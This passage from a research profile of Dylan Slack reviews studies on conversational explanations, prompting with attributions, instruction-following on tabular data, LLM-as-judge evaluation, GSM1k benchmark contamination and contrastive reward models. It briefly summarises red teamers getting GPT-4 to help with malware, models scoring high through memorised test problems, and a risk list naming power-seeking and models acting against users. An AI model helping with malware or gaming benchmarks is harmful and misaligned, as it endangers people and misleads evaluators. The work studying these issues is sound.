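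He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a fluent explanation makes people feel they understand more than they do. They write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their tests showed no significant improvement in either. They also added the GPT-4 group after registering their hypotheses, so the GPT-4 result needs to be replicated.

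None of these assistants works quite like TalkToModel, which accepts free-form questions as the GPT-4 chat did but gives scripted replies. The two studies are also compatible. The TalkToModel study shows that people can learn facts about a model faster and more accurately by asking questions. The study by He and colleagues shows that having such facts may not help people notice when the model is wrong, and can make them defer to it. For a hospital or bank choosing a tool, the second kind of study matters more, because a wrong decision harms someone even if the staff understood which features led to it.

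Ratings of confidence and ease of use cannot settle this either. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists classifying lesions, in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in their reliance behavior. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that conversation makes explanations more usable and engaging but creates new risks of misplaced trust and a false sense of understanding. It proposes testing people on tasks that require them to spot and correct for a model's errors.

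### Language models in 2023

TalkToModel uses a language model to help people ask questions about another model. Slack's next two papers were about improving language models' own predictions. Their results come from models in use in early 2023, which are far weaker than those of 2026.

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, used feature attributions as hints. Slack was a co-author. At the time, a common way to improve a language model's answers was to put a few solved examples in the prompt, with reasoning written by people. Their method, AMPLIFY, replaces that reasoning with automatically chosen key words:

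1. Pick a small stand-in model, such as GPT-2, because computing explanations for a very large model is expensive and its owner may not allow access to its internals.
2. Find practice questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the small model is most confidently wrong.
3. Use an attribution method to find the five words in each question that most support the correct answer, according to the small model.
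4. Put these questions in the prompt with their correct answers and a sentence that names the five words as important clues.

The team tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. These are the average accuracies:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Examples with human-written reasoning | 58.0% | 62.9% |
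| AMPLIFY | 67.2% | 72.7% |

The gains varied widely. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.0% to 91.6% on sarcasm, but only from 75.7% to 77.9% on common-sense questions.

It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. When Krishna and colleagues picked the examples at random instead of by the small model's confidence, GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0%, barely better than with answers alone, so the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. The main experiments don't include a prompt with the same hard examples but no key words, which would have separated the two effects. The key words also come from GPT-2, so they can be useful hints without explaining how GPT-3.5 reaches its answers.

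In *TABLET*, Slack and Singh (2023) asked whether written instructions could replace training data. For example, a doctor could describe the symptoms of a rare disease to a language model, and no hospital would have to share patient records. As a student at Haverford, Slack had complained that machine learning mostly ignores expert advice, and written instructions were a much more direct way to use it.

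TABLET is a set of 20 prediction tasks on tabular data, each with several versions of the instructions. Ten tasks involve judging whether a disease such as Ebola or whooping cough could explain a patient's symptoms, with instructions taken from medical references. The other ten cover subjects such as credit risk and customer turnover. To write instructions for these, Slack and Singh fitted a very simple model to the data, wrote out its logic and had GPT-3 turn it into ordinary prose.

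They tested Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct, GPT-J and, on some tasks, ChatGPT. They scored the models by F1, which combines how many cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On the medical tasks, instructions alone raised Flan-T5's score by 20% and ChatGPT's by 10%. With four solved examples in the prompt as well, the gains over the same prompt without instructions were 44% and 13%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives these larger figures as the gains without examples.)

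In 2023, ChatGPT averaged 0.68 and Flan-T5 0.66 when given instructions and a small number of examples. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, scored 0.38 with the same number of examples but 0.94 with the full training data.

The models also did not reliably follow the instructions. On six of the tasks, Slack and Singh swapped the labels in the instructions, so a model that followed them should have changed its answers. Flan-T5 gave the same answer as before in a median of 52% of cases, and Tk-Instruct in 49%. Flan-T5 also gave wrong answers for certain patients every time, across 30 different selections of examples. Slack and Singh attribute this to biases from the models' original training. This is a serious problem for the doctor with a rare disease, because her instructions are most valuable where they contradict what the model has already learned.

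### The dissertation

Slack's 2023 dissertation has two parts. The first, on robust explanations, contains the work on manipulated explanations and BayesLIME. The second, on using natural language to explain and develop models, contains the practitioner interviews, TalkToModel and TABLET. The dissertation has no chapters on SAFER or the paper led by Krishna.

In the dissertation's abstract, Slack writes that machine learning models have grown more complex, which has made them harder to understand and trust and increased their need for data. The chapters address these problems. The work on reliability examines when an explanation deserves trust, TalkToModel makes explanations easier to get and understand, and TABLET is intended to reduce the need for data.

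The two parts depend on each other most clearly in TalkToModel, which relies on LIME and KernelSHAP and so inherits their weaknesses. A misleading attribution reads as smoothly in conversation as a good one. The dissertation reports a test of TalkToModel's main safeguard, the automatic choice of explanation. The chosen explanations were significantly better than LIME or SHAP alone at separating the features that affect a prediction from those that don't, except in one comparison with LIME on credit data. However, the test scores explanations much as TalkToModel chooses them, by changing features and observing the prediction, so it would probably miss any flaw that the selection step misses.

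## Scale AI and later public record, from 2023

Slack joined Scale AI in 2023, the year he finished his doctorate. According to Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022), Alexandr Wang founded the company at 19, while at MIT, to label training data with a mix of machine learning and human judgment. The company says in a job advertisement online in May 2026, *Manager, Machine Learning Research Scientist, GenAI*, that it supplies data, infrastructure and tools to leading AI labs, businesses and government agencies.

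In his CV of about April 2024, Slack lists his job as machine learning research engineer from 2023 to 2024 and research scientist from 2024. He was research lead for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer; tool use, in which a model calls other software, such as a calculator; and "GPT detection", or recognizing text that a language model wrote. The CV doesn't give the purpose of the detection work, but a company that pays people to write training data has an obvious reason to check that they aren't pasting in a chatbot's answers. Hendryx, who led Scale's generative AI machine learning team as of September 2025 and co-wrote the three works described below, says teams he led built models to catch spam, cheating and fraud.

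### When can a model grade another model?

Scale AI announced a service for testing language models, with OpenAI as an early user. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) described methods for this kind of testing. Slack was one of its three equal first authors, with Jean Wang and Denis Semenenko.

People are good at judging which of two answers is better, but they are slow and expensive. A strong language model can do it cheaply, though its choice may depend on which answer it reads first. Slack and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge each pair ten times, five times in each order, and took the majority verdict. They measured its uncertainty by entropy:

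W = −Σ r log r

The sum runs over the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, neither), and r is each verdict's share of the ten votes. Ten identical votes give a W of 0. Slack and colleagues recommend accepting GPT-4's verdict when W is below 0.3 and having people judge the other pairs. With natural logarithms, a 9–1 split gives 0.33, so the rule accepts GPT-4's verdict only when all ten votes agree. BayesLIME had used uncertainty in a similar way, to choose which perturbations to run.

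The hardest test had 900 pairs, each with an answer by GPT-4 and a human expert's rewrite of it. GPT-4's confidence was high for roughly 300 of them, and its judgments matched people's on close to 78% of those. With people grading the rest, the combined method reached about 90% agreement using about 65% of the usual annotation time. Much of that agreement comes from the pairs people graded, since the test treats human judgments as correct. The paper's introduction gives lower figures of 86% agreement with up to 20% of the work automated. The method saved far more time when one answer was clearly better. For answers by Llama 2 70B and the much smaller Falcon 7B, it came close to 100% agreement in 10% of the usual time.

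Some of GPT-4's confident verdicts were wrong. When Llama refused a question on ethical grounds and Falcon answered it, people tended to prefer Falcon's answer, while GPT-4 tended to prefer Llama's refusal. One such question asked for the symptoms of starvation. GPT-4 also misjudged questions about events after its training.

Slack and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is biased toward its own writing, but their figures indicate the opposite. GPT-4 agreed with people on 76% of the pairs where people preferred the human rewrite, and on only 54% where they preferred GPT-4's original. If GPT-4 favored its own writing, it should have agreed more often when people preferred the original. Claude 2.0, which had written neither answer, showed the same pattern (70% and 50%), so both graders may have favored the rewrites.

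In the safety tests, red teamers, who try to get harmful answers out of a model, tried to make GPT-4 help with malware. Fourteen generalists, experienced in red teaming but not specifically in malware, reported success in 80% of their attempts. Experts in computer science and information security who worked without examples reported 46%, but they rated the harm from their successes as more severe. Other experts, who received examples of earlier successful attacks, reported 52% even on tasks without an example. An automatic tool had the lowest success rate, although it counted any reply containing code as a success.

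The testers scored their own attempts, which makes the 80% hard to interpret. Of the generalists' successful conversations, 59% were flagged as needing an expert to judge the harm.

### A fresh arithmetic test

A test can also mislead if a model has already seen the questions. Language models learn from internet text, and popular tests are often online with their solutions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Slack as one of the paper's fourteen authors, and a later version adds a fifteenth.

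The team had people write a new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and must work out the selling price that would earn him $24. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. The team then removed some so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

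A lower score on GSM1k suggests prior exposure to the old test only if GSM1k is no harder. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.07 old ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.

The worst models scored 8% lower on the new test. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on it, and the pattern was weaker in Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do some arithmetic: Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have memorized.

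Strong models may have done well because their developers kept test problems out of the training data, or because the models could solve new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they think it unlikely that the company kept test problems out of the training data for only its largest model.

To look for memorization, they measured how predictable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

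(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives each piece of text given the text before it, and c is the number of characters. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training. Models that gave higher probabilities to GSM8K text also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p-value 0.03). The abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself, so the relationship is fairly weak.

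Several models don't fit the pattern. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22b predicted the test's text least well and its instruction-trained version predicted it best, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but those models' scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorization explains only part of the gap. Developers may also have trained on problems that resemble the test, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

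The best models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so in 2026 it is too easy a test to separate the leading ones. Contamination is still a problem for harder tests. Zhang and colleagues named SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, among the public benchmarks the field relied on. In February 2026 OpenAI said that one version, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The GSM1k team kept its problems private and promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%.

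### Teaching a reward model to judge unfinished answers

Slack's other 2024 paper belongs to his work on human feedback. In RLHF, a language model produces far more answers than people could read, so a second model, called a reward model, scores them. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where people have marked one answer, y₊, as better than the other, y₋. Training tries to reduce

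−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, this comes to 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it comes to 1.31, so training moves them toward the order people chose.

The result is a single score for a whole answer. If a long math solution goes wrong in the third line, the score doesn't identify that line, and paying people to mark every step is expensive. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Vaskar Nath, Slack and colleagues tried to get this information from ordinary preference pairs. Nath and Slack were equal first authors, and all seven authors worked at Scale AI.

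As a reward model reads an answer, it produces a long list of numbers at each word or part of a word, representing the text so far. The new method adds a contrastive objective, which makes some of these lists more alike and others less alike. It picks a point in the better answer and a later point in the same answer, and pulls their lists together. It also picks a point in the better answer and one in the worse answer, and pushes theirs apart. Training tries to increase

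log σ(f(s, g₊)) + log(1 − σ(f(s′, g₋)))

where s and s′ are points in the better answer, g₊ is a point after s, g₋ is a point in the worse answer, and f measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward model learns from this objective and the usual one together. Its final score comes from the same lists of numbers, so the score should reflect whether an answer is heading somewhere good.

The lists are also useful on their own. Nath and colleagues averaged the lists from the ends of all the preferred answers in the training data and called the result a goal state. A partial solution's similarity to the goal state, called its Q-value, indicates whether the solution is heading toward a good answer. In one donut example, the Q-value fell when the solution wrongly multiplied the price per dozen by the number per dozen.

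On math problems, the method made reward models better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. AUROC, the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, rose by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH. The reward model had learned from the training problems of both. On five other tests, AUROC rose by an average of 0.04.

The team then generated 50 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Discarding solutions with a negative Q-value before choosing the answer raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K and from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH. Stopping each solution at its first negative value would have avoided generating 55.6% of the text on MATH. But the filter is crude, because it removed 65.6% of the MATH solutions, and the published averages suggest that these included more than half of the correct ones.

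In the most practical test, the reward models trained a language model to solve math problems. These are its accuracies, averaged over four runs for the trained versions:

| Test | Before training | Standard reward model | With contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| MATH | 43.6% | 43.4% | 45.1% |
| algebra222 | 65.6% | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
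| Asdiv | 77.7% | 77.4% | 79.5% |
| mawps | 93.5% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| svamp | 79.6% | 78.5% | 81.2% |

The average gain over the standard reward model, weighted by test size, was 1.7 points. Nath and colleagues suggest that the gain was modest because the preference pairs came from a different language model, Mixtral. Their method did about as well as DPO on GSM8K and MATH and better on the other five tests. DPO trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Every version started from the same language model, so leaked GSM8K problems are unlikely to explain the differences.

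Gains outside mathematics are harder to judge. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the reward model picked the answer people preferred 70.5% of the time, up from 68.2%. The team also used the method to steer Llama 3 toward answers resembling 20 good examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the steered model had a win rate of 54.8%, against 45.2% for a model trained on the same examples. The team reported this 9.6-point gap as a 9.6% improvement in helpfulness. Slack's technical report had shown how often GPT-4 disagrees with people on close comparisons.

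As a side effect, the method can give an unfinished answer a high score because it looks likely to turn out well, even when a user would want it penalized for being incomplete. This could matter for tasks like creative writing.

### Position since 2024 and statements on AI risk

Slack's last confirmed position is research scientist at Scale AI in 2024. He listed the position on his website that April, and the reward model paper from July gave Scale AI as his affiliation. In June 2026, his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, named no employer, and the newest of its three papers was the arithmetic study from May 2024. These sources do not show whether he stayed at Scale AI or left.

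Slack's website, CV and Hugging Face profile contain no statement on AI governance or the wider risks of AI. The closest thing is a list of risk categories for testers that he and five colleagues wrote in the 2023 technical report. They include the possibility that a language model creates new dangers by seeking power or through misalignment, meaning that its behavior departs from what people intend. They also warn that a model with access to tools could act against its user's goals, and that the harm could become more severe as its access widens. They limited the list to direct risks that developers can reduce, and left out effects on jobs. The list doesn't show how likely Slack thinks these dangers are or what he thinks governments should do about them.
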